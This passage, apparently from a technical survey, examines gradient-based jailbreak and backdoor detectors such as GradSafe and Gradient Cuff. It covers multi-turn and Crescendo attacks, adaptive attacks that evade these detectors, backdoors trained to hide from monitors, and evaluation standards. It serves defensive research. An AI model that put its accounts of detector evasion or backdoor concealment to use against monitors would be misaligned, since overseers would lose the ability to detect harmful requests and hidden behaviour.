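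Gradient Cuff is more likely to catch jailbreaks disguised in unfamiliar ways because it does not compare prompts with known examples. The best evidence is its success on Base64 jailbreaks, which Llama Guard 2 mostly missed. However, Hu and colleagues took their harmless queries from ordinary chatbot use, so the test does not show whether harmless Base64 requests would be refused too. A small model may respond erratically to any encoded text. Gradient Cuff would also miss a jailbreak so reliable that the model still answers after every disturbance. AutoDAN may come close to this on Vicuna, where more than half of its prompts got through.

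### What the detector inherits from safety training

A gradient test can only use distinctions the model already makes. If the developer did not train the model to refuse some kind of harmful request, such as one involving a new technology, "Sure" is a normal reply to it. GradSafe then has no refusal to detect, and Gradient Cuff finds that the model consistently answers. A separate classifier can learn the new category from labelled examples without changing the model it protects.

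A model's excessive caution can also carry over to detectors that use its gradients. In examples that Chiniya and colleagues ran on Llama-2, both GradSafe and Gradient-Controlled Decoding flagged questions about how to get scissors, avoid pregnancy and ask a roommate to move out. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding similar questions to the safe reference prompts, but this may not help much, because the choice of safe prompts made little difference in Xie and colleagues' tests.

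More safety training does not always improve GradSafe. Xin and colleagues found that it caught 43% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-2, 8% on Llama 3.1 and 73% on Mistral 7B, although AutoDAN writes different prompts for each model. In Sheta and colleagues' tests on whole conversations, GradSafe performed close to chance on Qwen2.5 7B, a safety-trained model from Alibaba. A developer who retrains a model would therefore have to recompute the reference gradients and test the detector again.

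An operator could avoid some of this by calculating the gradients on a different model from the answering model. GradSafe needs only the text of the prompt, so Llama-2 could screen prompts for a model whose parameters the operator cannot access. A disguise that works on the answering model might not work on Llama-2. But Llama-2 would also have to interpret the prompt, and a small, old model may be unable to decode an encoded request that a newer one can decode and answer.

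## How a gradient test for jailbreaks fares on real conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages so that no single message looks like a jailbreak. Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe only on single prompts. In September 2026, Sheta and colleagues applied it to whole conversations with the same scoring rule. A text scores high when its gradient, computed with "Sure" as the reply, resembles those of known unsafe prompts. The results were mostly poor. Careless implementation is an unlikely reason, because Minghong Fang, who helped develop GradSafe, took part in the study.

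### Scoring a conversation with a sliding window

GradSafe scores one piece of text at a time, so applying it to a conversation requires choosing which parts to score. Sheta and colleagues' version has four steps.

1. It discards the model's replies and keeps the user's turns.
2. For each user turn, it joins that turn to the ones just before it, up to a fixed window size.
3. It computes the GradSafe score of each window.
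4. It gives the conversation the highest of its window scores.

With a window size of three, a five-turn conversation has five windows: turn 1, turns 1–2, turns 1–3, turns 2–4 and turns 3–5. If their scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.06, the conversation gets the highest score, 0.15. With a window size of one, the detector scores every turn separately. An alternative, accumulated scoring, joins all the user's turns into one text and scores it once.

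Taking the highest window score lets one suspicious window flag a conversation, but it also gives long conversations more chances to score high by accident. Suppose the detector can't separate attacks from harmless text, so every window's score comes from the same distribution. A three-turn attack would then outrank a five-turn harmless conversation three times in eight (an AUROC of 0.375), and a five-turn attack would outrank a two-turn harmless conversation five times in seven (0.71). The results therefore depend partly on how long the test conversations are.

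### The attacks and the harmless conversations

| Conversations | Number | Origin | User turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks | 537 | Professional red-teamers | 5.4 on average |
| Crescendo attacks | 149 | An automated attacker, successful cases only | 3.1 on average |
| Real conversations | 2,000 | WildChat | Matched to the human-written attacks |
| Synthetic harmless conversations | 183 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly two |

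Li, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the human-written attacks for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers (people who attack systems to find weaknesses), mostly to break versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. The red-teamers were not trying to evade GradSafe.

The real conversations come from *WildChat*, a collection of a million chats that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. The synthetic ones are polite exchanges about topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies.

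### Synthetic and real conversations give opposite impressions

Sheta and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the human-written attacks and synthetic conversations, then applied it to the real conversations. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scoring | Harmless conversations | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-turn windows | Synthetic | 0.984 | 8.7% |
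| Three-turn windows | Real | 0.761 | 90.9% |
| Accumulated | Synthetic | 0.978 | 15.3% |
| Accumulated | Real | 0.738 | 90.7% |

The threshold that makes the detector look nearly perfect on synthetic data would block nine out of ten real users. With three-turn windows, the published F1 implies that this threshold caught about 525 of the 537 attacks. It also flagged about 1,817 real conversations, so 22% of the flagged conversations were attacks, compared with 21% if conversations had been flagged at random.

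The synthetic conversations are shorter and cleaner than the real ones, which makes them easier to separate from attacks. Long conversations have more chances to be flagged, but that can't explain the whole drop in performance, because accumulated scoring computes only one score per conversation and its performance fell just as far.

The choice of threshold probably made the false alarms worse. Attacks outnumbered synthetic conversations by about three to one. With that mix, the threshold that gives the best F1 tends to be low, because missing attacks lowers F1 more than flagging a few harmless conversations does. Sheta and colleagues report a threshold of 0.0205 for Llama 3.1, compared with the 0.25 that Xie and colleagues used on Llama-2. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but the scores of attacks and real conversations still overlap. When three-turn scoring flagged 10% of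 real conversations, it caught only 40% of the attacks.

The original threshold of 0.25 can also miss attacks. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which runs jailbreak detectors on encrypted prompts, tested GradSafe at this threshold on Llama 3 8B. GradSafe let through 99.8% of 600 multi-turn attacks, though only about 16% of these produced a harmful reply without a defence.

Thresholds also transfer poorly for single prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set GradSafe's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied it to real prompts from ToxicChat. They also recalibrated the detector on real prompts, with target flag rates of 5% and 1%. The attack figures are averages over twelve families of jailbreak.

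| Model | Harmless real prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, 5% real threshold | Attacks caught, 1% real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 26.0% | 74.4% | 41.0% | 21.3% |

The false alarms are much less severe than in Sheta and colleagues' test, but they go in the same direction. The Llama-2 figure could be due to chance, because the curated calibration set had only 200 prompts. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations also exceeded its target false-alarm rate on all four models, so the problem is not specific to gradients.

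### Why one-turn windows did best

The next table gives AUROCs against the real conversations for each window size. The third column shows the share of human-written attacks the detector caught on Llama when it flagged 10% of real conversations.

| Scoring | Llama, human-written | Llama, attacks caught | Llama, Crescendo | Qwen, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.502 | 0.561 |
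| Two turns | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| Three turns | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven turns | 0.736 | – | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Accumulated | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.316 | 0.591 |

More context made GradSafe worse at detecting the human-written attacks, even though these were spread over several turns. One-turn windows also worked best for each of the six main tactics the red-teamers used. Many of these attacks apparently contain at least one turn that looks suspicious on its own.

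Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless text pulls the gradient away from the unsafe reference. As a simplified example, suppose an unsafe turn contributes a gradient of length 1 in the direction of the reference, and each harmless turn adds one of the same length at right angles to all the others. The cosine similarity with the reference is 1 for the unsafe turn alone, 0.58 with two harmless turns added and 0.38 with six. In a real model, the gradient for a joined text is not the sum of the gradients for its parts, so the example shows only the general tendency.

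One-turn windows outperform accumulated scoring by more in long conversations, which fits this explanation. In conversations with at least seven user turns, one-turn windows reached an AUROC of 0.862 and accumulated scoring reached 0.741, a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for all conversations.

In the Crescendo experiment, 51 of the 200 automated attacks stopped when the attacker model's prompt grew too long, and Sheta and colleagues kept only the original harmful request for each. These single requests get the same score with every window size, so any change in their AUROC must come from the harmless conversations. The published results with and without these requests imply that their AUROC rose from 0.83 with one-turn windows to 0.86 with three-turn windows and 0.93 with accumulated scoring. More context therefore lowers the scores of harmless conversations too, but it hurts detection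 of the human-written attacks because their scores fall even more. The AUROC of 0.83 also shows that even a plain harmful request often scores lower than the most suspicious turn of an ordinary conversation.

Activation-based detectors have a similar problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. Taking the highest token score instead fixed the misses, but one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, so a maximum over short windows can work well when the underlying score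 separates the two groups.

### Crescendo attacks score no higher than ordinary conversations

Crescendo begins with innocent questions and uses the model's replies to move toward a harmful answer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with Finland's defences in the Winter War. The user asks about homemade defences, then Molotov cocktails, and finally, "how did they make them?" A one-turn window doesn't show what "them" refers to.

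Sheta and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model run Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B. On the 149 successful attacks, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.50 with one-turn windows and 0.31 with three-turn windows. The attacker model had not optimised its prompts to evade GradSafe. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then rank the human-written attacks below harmless conversations.

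Differences in length explain part of this result. The Crescendo attacks averaged about three turns, while the harmless conversations matched the length of the longer human-written attacks. As the earlier example shows, this can push the AUROC well below 0.5 even if individual turns score alike. But the AUROC was still 0.32 with accumulated scoring, which gives each conversation only one score. The successful attacks therefore do seem to produce gradients less like the unsafe reference than ordinary conversations do.

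Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments suggest why. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies using the activations of Llama 3 8B, then applied it to the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations. The more of the earlier conversation the model's input included, the more its activations resembled those for harmless replies. If the model processes the request as ordinary, GradSafe has little sign of refusal to detect. This may also be why GradSafe misses requests disguised as programming tasks.

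Sheta and colleagues point out that GradSafe does not check the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appears. But including those replies might not be enough. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the model represented the final answer as mostly harmless even with the earlier replies in its context.

Some of the 149 attacks may also be milder than the label suggests. An automated scorer determined which ones had succeeded, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the results of such scorers didn't always match their own definition of success.

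### A second model and three attempted repairs

On Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe was close to guessing at every window size, even though Sheta and colleagues built a new unsafe reference for that model. Accumulated scoring did best, which reverses the order on Llama and doesn't fit the dilution explanation, but the differences are small enough to be chance. A test on plain harmful prompts would show whether the method fails on Qwen generally or only on conversations. In Tehabsim and colleagues' single-prompt tests, GradSafe's average AUROC was about 0.94 on the two Llama models but only 0.79 on Mistral and 0.81 on Vicuna, so its performance varies between models even without multiple turns.

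Sheta and colleagues also tried three ways to improve three-turn scoring on Llama.

- The first compared the score with a baseline for the surrounding context, by subtraction or division. The three versions had AUROCs between 0.667 and 0.717, compared with 0.761 for the original.
- The second estimated the gradient directions typical of harmless conversations and removed them. On a sample of 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations, this lowered the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.704.
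- The third built the unsafe reference from multi-turn attacks. The AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.751, but the test had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, which is too few to rule out a modest improvement.

The second result does not fully fit the dilution explanation. If harmless turns only added gradients at right angles to the unsafe signal, removing the directions of those gradients should have improved detection. Detection got worse, which suggests that attacks and harmless conversations share some of the directions GradSafe relies on, so better filtering of context may not separate them.

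### How much the benign set and the baseline matter

Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text among the 2,000 real conversations and kept them because such text is a normal part of real traffic. Some detections counted as false alarms may therefore be correct. Zhao and colleagues found that 10.5% of WildChat's user turns were marked toxic by at least one of two classifiers. Most of the toxic turns were sexual, and one of GradSafe's original unsafe prompts asks for a pornographic story, so the detector could reasonably flag many of them.

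This can't account for most of the drop. Even if 30% of the real conversations were unsafe and scored like the human-written attacks, the three-turn AUROC on the rest would be only 0.87, compared with 0.98 on synthetic data. The synthetic threshold would still flag at least 87% of those remaining conversations. For single prompts, the false-positive rate changed little when Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat entries with explicit jailbreak markers.

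The study provides little evidence about whether GradSafe is better than a separate safety classifier. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.45 on the human-written attacks, and its best F1 was identical to that of flagging every conversation. But its developers designed it to classify prompts and replies by type of harm, and Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user's turns. It would also flag much of the sexual content in WildChat, and this test counts those flags as errors.

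The results cover one gradient detector on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Gradient Cuff, which measures how stable a model's refusals are, might respond differently to long conversations. Larger models might also represent the purpose of a gradual attack more clearly, but neither study tested this.

### What a clean benchmark leaves out

A high AUROC on synthetic harmless conversations is weak evidence that a detector will work in deployment, because these conversations usually leave out the cases that cause false alarms, such as violent fiction, questions about crime or angry messages. *SafeDream* (April 2026), which presents a multi-turn detector, avoids some of the flaws in Sheta and colleagues' synthetic set. GPT-4o writes a harmless counterpart to each attack, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns. But the procedure replaces any conversation that any of three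 safety classifiers flags, which removes many of the harmless conversations most likely to confuse a detector.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses a more demanding mixture of conversations from five real collections and harmless synthetic ones that, like attacks, change topic or gradually become more complex. This mixture can test whether a detector responds to harm or only to how the conversation develops.

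A threshold set on real conversations can still be misleading if they differ from a service's own traffic. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one user turn, but Sheta and colleagues excluded these and selected 580 long ones to match the attacks. A service with mostly short conversations would have fewer windows per conversation, and so probably fewer false alarms at the same threshold. They recommend setting thresholds on the service's own harmless traffic and adjusting them for conversation length.

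## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs attacks to evade it. Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and some detectors failed even then. In Sheta and colleagues' tests, for example, GradSafe ranked Crescendo attacks no higher than ordinary conversations. Only a few gradient detectors have been tested against adaptive attackers.

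### What the attacker controls and knows

| The attacker controls | Example | What the attacker can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the input | An adversarial image or a jailbreak prompt | The model and the detector |
| Part of the training data | Images with a backdoor trigger | How the developer trains the model and screens the data |
| The whole training process | A backdoored model that others download | The operator's trusted set and detector |

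An attacker who controls only the input has to find inputs that the existing detector misses, while one who trains the model can also shape the signals the detector uses.

Attackers also differ in what they know. They may be unaware of the detector, know its type but not its parameters, or know everything about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against attackers at these levels of knowledge and bypassed all of them. Partial knowledge can be enough, because an attack that works on the attacker's own copy of a detector often works on the original too.

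Secrecy therefore offers limited protection. An operator of GradSafe could replace the four published reference prompts with private ones. But in the original tests, random pairs of unsafe prompts worked nearly as well as the published pair, which suggests that different unsafe prompts produce similar references. If so, an attacker wouldn't need to know which prompts the operator chose.

### Why the score becomes a second target

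An attacker facing an undefended classifier only needs to cause a wrong answer. With a detector in place, the attacker must also keep the input's score on the normal side of the threshold. If the score varies smoothly with the input, the attacker can calculate how it responds to each pixel, as attacks already do for the loss, and look for a change that achieves both aims. This is easier when the scoring method is fixed, because the attacker can test changes on a copy before sending anything to the real system.

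When the score is itself a gradient, the attacker has to differentiate twice. This takes more computation, but standard software can do it. If the score has no exact derivative, as with Gradient Cuff's count of refusals, the attacker can still use trial and error.

The detector therefore helps only to the extent that fooling the model conflicts with evading the detector. For some gradient scores, these aims hardly conflict. High-confidence attacks already shrink the gradient computed with the predicted class, so if a detector flags large gradients, an attacker can achieve both aims by making the model more confident in the wrong class. The 2018 test that rejected images with large input gradients also missed most of the images designed to evade it.

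### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Researchers often turned to detection because it seemed easier than building a classifier that gives the right answer under attack. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size *e* can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size *e*/2.

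The proof treats the detector and its classifier as one system that either assigns the image a class or flags it. The system is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within distance *e*. The new classifier handles an image that an attacker may have altered by up to *e*/2 as follows.

1. It runs the detector. If the detector doesn't flag the image, the classifier returns the class that the detector's system gives.
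2. If the detector flags the image, the classifier searches everything within *e*/2 of it for an image that the detector does not flag.
3. If it finds one, it returns that image's class.
4. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose *e* is 8, meaning that each pixel can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker changes each pixel in a photograph of a cat by up to 4, and the detector flags the result. The detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 of the altered one, so the search is certain to find an accepted image within that distance. That image may not be the original, but it differs from the original by at most 8. Since the detector is robust up to 8, any image it accepts within 8 of the original has the class "cat", so the new classifier gives the right answer. The same reasoning applies if the detector accepts the altered image in step 1.

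This classifier is impractical because of the search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are 9^3072 images to check. Neural networks are too irregular for any known shortcut to guarantee an answer.

Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful check on published claims, because the construction needs no extra training data. Evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training (training on attacked images) can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. A detector that implies a far better classifier is therefore probably weaker than its tests suggest, though it could be a breakthrough.

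To make the comparison, Tramèr converted each detector's published error rates into a minimum robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + classifier's ordinary error rate)

The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. These included LID and the Mahalanobis score, the usual baselines for gradient detectors. The Mahalanobis results implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 10 per pixel, where the best classifier reached 59%. LID's results implied 99% on handwritten digits, where the best classifier reached 72%. GraN performed about as well as these baselines against similar attacks, so its scores need the same caution.

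The figures are implausible mainly because most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. But results against a weak adaptive attack can be just as misleading. Raghuram and colleagues tested a 2021 detector on digits against an adaptive attack, and it missed at most 5% of attacked images while flagging at most 20% of clean ones. The attack could change a digit by more than the average distance to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large are enough to replace one digit with another, so the detector should have done no better than chance.

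Conversely, by the theorem, a classifier robust to *e*/2 yields an equally impractical detector robust to *e*. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship well. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed robust accuracy was 39% for a classifier facing changes of up to 4 and 37% for a detector facing changes of up to 8.

The theorem applies only when the attacker must keep the altered input within a set distance of the original. It does not cover stickers or patches placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a true distance. It also gives no useful limit for jailbreak prompts, because the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

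### Jailbreak prompts designed to pass

Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff against adaptive versions of three attacks. In the adaptive GCG attack, the attacker had full access to the model and knew how the detector worked. In the adaptive PAIR and TAP attacks, the attacker saw only the protected model's replies. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts refused.

| Attack | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, adaptive | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, adaptive |
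|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8 | 98.6 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| PAIR | 77.0 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 35.6 |
| TAP | 95.0 | 89.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |

Adaptive GCG had the most information but almost no success. It lowered the median gradient norm that Gradient Cuff estimates from 1,013 to 930 on Llama-2 and from 876 to 636 on Vicuna, but the thresholds were 429 and 131, so most prompts remained far above them. Hu and colleagues explain that the search is much harder because the adaptive attack has to find a string that works on many perturbed copies of the prompt at once. A better search might still succeed, so this is only weak evidence that the detector is robust to attackers with full access.

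Adaptive PAIR had much less access but halved the refusal rate on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff still did better against this attack than SmoothLLM and a filter that rejects improbable text. Its reported lead implies refusal rates of about 19% and 20% for them, respectively. As in the original tests, the figures count only refusals, so they don't measure whether the adaptive prompts also drew answers that were less harmful, and therefore less useful to the attacker.

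GradSafe appears to be more vulnerable. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack which changes only the prompt makes GradSafe ineffective. The paper proposes a rival defence, so independent replication would be useful, but the result is unsurprising for a smooth score with a fixed reference.

### Backdoors designed to pass

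An attacker who plants a backdoor needs it both to work and to stay hidden, and these goals can conflict. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for their detector, Cognitive Distillation, in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*. The detector uses gradient steps to find the smallest part of each image that still gives the same model output. In an image with a trigger, this part is usually very small, even when the trigger covers the whole image, because the model relies on only a few of the trigger's features.

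The first adaptive attack used larger or more visible triggers, so that the model would rely on more of the image. This weakened detection, but the trigger had to be about as large as the main object to escape detection, and a person would notice a trigger that large. The second attack used fainter triggers or fewer poisoned images, which also weakened detection but made the backdoor less reliable.

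In the third, the attacker controlled the whole training process and added a penalty intended to spread the model's attention evenly over each triggered image. The penalty acted on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The results depended on the trigger:

- For small patches and several other triggers, the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.8. With the BadNets patch, the backdoor still worked every time.
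- For triggers that change the style of the whole image, the detector's measurements moved toward normal, but the backdoor then succeeded at most 40% of the time. With a trigger that imitates an Instagram filter, it succeeded only 15.6% of the time.
- For three other triggers, the backdoor became unreliable and the detector still caught it.

These results are encouraging for the defender, but the penalty did not target the quantity that Cognitive Distillation measures, and Huang, Ma and colleagues report only one penalty strength. A more direct attack might find a better compromise for the attacker.

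Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on ASSET. The attacker knew every detail of the method and the datasets, and altered the poisoned images so that ASSET's detector network would treat them as clean. Figures in the table are percentages, and "success" means the share of triggered images that the final model assigns to the attacker's class.

| Attack | Poison found, original | Poison found, adaptive | Success without defence, original | Success without defence, adaptive | Success after ASSET, adaptive |
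|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5 | 60.6 | 96.5 | 93.1 | 58.3 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 83.7 | 8.4 |
| WaNet | 90.7 | 65.3 | 99.4 | 41.2 | 11.4 |
| ISSBA | 95.6 | 80.6 | 92.6 | 84.1 | 22.5 |
| Label Consistent | 96.2 | 41.4 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 20.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 34.2 | 2.4 |
| Narcissus | 92.0 | 36.0 | 99.7 | 25.3 | 5.5 |

On average, ASSET found 67% of the adaptive poison, down from 96%. But the alterations also interfered with the triggers. ASSET missed almost two thirds of the poisoned Narcissus images, but the alterations had cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 25.3% even before any filtering. BadNets is the worrying exception, because the alterations barely weakened it and it still succeeded more than half the time after ASSET filtered the data.

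Pan and colleagues then used the images ASSET flagged to train the backdoor out of the model, much as Anti-Backdoor Learning does. This reduced every attack's success rate below 4%. For the Label Consistent attack, however, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37% of the clean images, and unlearning those reduced the model's accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%.

ASSET found 83% to 100% of the poison when the attacker prepared the images on one network architecture and the defender used another. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret greatly reduces the risk. Their test used only one pair of architectures, so it is limited evidence for relying on secrecy.

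Another advantage of ASSET over a test such as GradSafe is that the defender trains the detector network after receiving the attacker's data, so the attacker has to predict how that network will turn out. GradSafe's reference and threshold are already fixed when the attacker writes the prompt.

### A fuller test of an activation-based detector

Researchers have tested some detectors that use no gradients more thoroughly against adaptive attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector of adversarial images that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The first part of the detector uses small networks, trained on normal images, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The second part slightly transforms the image and checks whether the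 prediction changes more than expected from the change in the internal features.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and AutoAttack images. Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together, allowing changes of up to 8 per pixel. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabeled the image and the detector failed to flag it. With the detector set to flag 5% of normal images, the system withstood 21% to 23% of the attacks, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to each aim. With the detector set to flag 50% of normal images, the system withstood 69% to 75%.

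They also measured how strongly the two aims conflicted. For 1,000 successful PGD images, they compared the direction that would make the classifier more wrong with the direction that would lower the detector's reconstruction score. The cosine similarity between the two directions had a median of −0.76 and was negative for 99.8% of the images. Despite this strong conflict, most attacks still succeeded. A series of small steps can eventually satisfy both aims even if they conflict at one point.

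The system did far better when the classifier was adversarially trained, withstanding 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Much of the improvement is probably due to the classifier, because a rival detector, BEYOND, also withstood 93% when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, although at a false-positive rate of 25%.

Tramèr's check gives no strong reason to doubt the combined figure. Yun and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. If that was 85% of all images, the minimum robust accuracy by Tramèr's stricter definition would be about 0.85 × (1 − 0.07 − 0.05), or 75%. The theorem then implies a classifier that is 75% accurate under changes of up to 4, which is below the 79% reached by the best one Tramèr cites.

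Another test used a gradient-free attack that tries up to 1,000 altered versions of each image. The undefended classifier withstood 6% of these attacks and the protected system withstood 98%. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the attack used only the classifier's output and was not designed to lower the detector's score.

### Are gradients harder to disguise than activations?

Adaptive attacks have also weakened activation-based detectors for language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a defence that strengthens a model's refusals when its activations look suspicious. According to one judge model, the defence reduced the success of a GCG attack on Mistral 7B from 41% to 18%, but an attack that accounted for the defence succeeded 44% of the time. According to a second judge, the rate rose only from 5% to 12%. Such failures are one reason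 researchers are interested in gradients as an alternative signal.

If the attacker controls only the input, gradients have no advantage over activations in principle. The backward pass computes them from the input, activations, label and parameters, so it adds no information about the input. Gradients may still be harder to fool in practice. An activation-based detector may use only one or two layers, so an attacker has to disguise only those. A gradient over the whole network depends on every layer, which could make it harder to imitate. Last-layer scores such as GradNorm lack this advantage, and the reported attack on GradSafe suggests that using many layers is not enough protection.

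An attacker who trains the model can change how its activations relate to its gradients, so making the activations on triggered prompts look normal does not directly force the gradients to look normal. This may be why functional attribution still perfectly separated triggered from clean prompts on the language model that Keenan and colleagues had trained to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector. But this result doesn't show that functional attribution would work on a model trained to make triggered inputs score as normal on the gradient-based measure itself.

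None of the gradient-detector studies discussed so far reports a test against the second kind of model, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest is the input-gradient penalty in the Cognitive Distillation experiments, which involved a different gradient and detector.

The outcome is hard to predict. If Keenan and colleagues are right that a backdoor has to use parameters that hardly affect normal behaviour, forcing it to share parameters with that behaviour should either weaken the backdoor or reduce the model's accuracy. That would be an advantage over activations, which were disguised in the language model while its backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt tested. However, a large model may have enough spare capacity for the backdoor's gradients to look normal without much of either effect. Training against functional attribution takes a lot of computation, because the score comes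 from many perturbed copies of the model, but an attacker might succeed with a rough approximation of it.

### What a convincing evaluation would include

The failures above suggest several requirements for a test of any gradient detector.

- **An attack on the real score.** The attacker should know the detector, its references and its threshold, and should try several ways of combining the two aims. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious combination often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.
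- **Evidence that the attack works.** Its success should rise as the attacker gets more computing time or more freedom to change the input. If a detector still appears to work when the attacker can replace the input entirely, as in the test on digits, the attack is faulty.
- **An attack without gradients that also observes the detector's decisions.** This would show whether the detector is robust or merely has derivatives that are hard to use.
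- **A strict count of successes at a fixed threshold.** *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines an activation-based jailbreak defence, counts an attack only if the output is unsafe and the detector fails to flag it. The threshold should come from normal traffic, and the false-positive rate should appear beside the result.
- **The cost to the attacker.** This includes a more visible trigger, a less reliable backdoor or a less harmful reply. For language models, more than one judge should assess harm, since two judges can disagree as widely as they did on Mistral.
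- **A comparison with activations.** An activation-based detector should face an equally determined attack on the same model. If the threat includes a malicious developer, the test also needs a model trained against the gradient score.

The study by Yun and colleagues comes closest to this standard, although their detector uses no gradients. They still leave stronger optimisation, repeated attempts from different starting points and further query-based attacks to future work.

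## What gradient signals could add to runtime monitoring, and at what cost

A deployed language model needs only forward passes to answer users, so a gradient test adds computation, and the operator has to decide whether the extra detections justify it. For jailbreak prompts, published comparisons suggest that some methods requiring less computation do better. Gradient tests are easier to justify as an occasional second check on such a method, but the benefit still depends on how often the two methods make the same mistakes.

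### What computing a gradient adds

In an ordinary forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses those activations again, so the software has to keep them for every layer or recompute them.

The backward pass also takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At an ordinary layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass needs one multiplication of the same size to send the error to the previous layer and another to compute the gradient of the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 500 tokens, the forward pass takes about 8 trillion operations and the backward pass about 16 trillion.

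Services process many prompts in one batch, so keeping each user's gradient separate also takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of this model takes up 16 GB, as much as the model itself, so separate gradients for a batch of 32 prompts would take up 512 GB. Software can avoid most of this memory use by computing one layer's gradient at a time, comparing it with the reference and discarding it.

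The operator also needs the weights. A company that pays for access to another developer's model usually can't compute gradients on it. A company that hosts its own model may store the weights in compressed form and use fast inference software that has no backward pass. It would then need a second copy of the model for the test.

These costs differ greatly between the methods.

| Signal | Example | Extra work for each input |
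|---|---|---|
| Last-layer gradient norm | GradNorm | A few sums over numbers from the normal forward pass |
| Full parameter gradient | GradSafe | One forward and one backward pass with the stand-in reply |
| Estimated gradient of the refusal rate | Gradient Cuff | Up to 110 sampled replies |
| Losses under altered parameters | Functional attribution | A forward pass through each of many altered models |

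The closed form for the last layer also works for a language model. The errors are the predicted next-token probabilities minus the stand-in reply, and the service already computes those probabilities. Gradient Cuff requires far more computation, mostly for harmless users' prompts. It can stop after ten replies if the model refuses a prompt outright, but it needs all 110 if the model answers.

### Measured costs and detection rates

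*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and memory that various guardrails add to Llama 3 8B. Without a guardrail, the model took 0.86 seconds to respond. The table gives averages over six kinds of jailbreak. "Let through" is the share of attacks that the guardrail failed to block, and "successful" is the share that also got a harmful reply.

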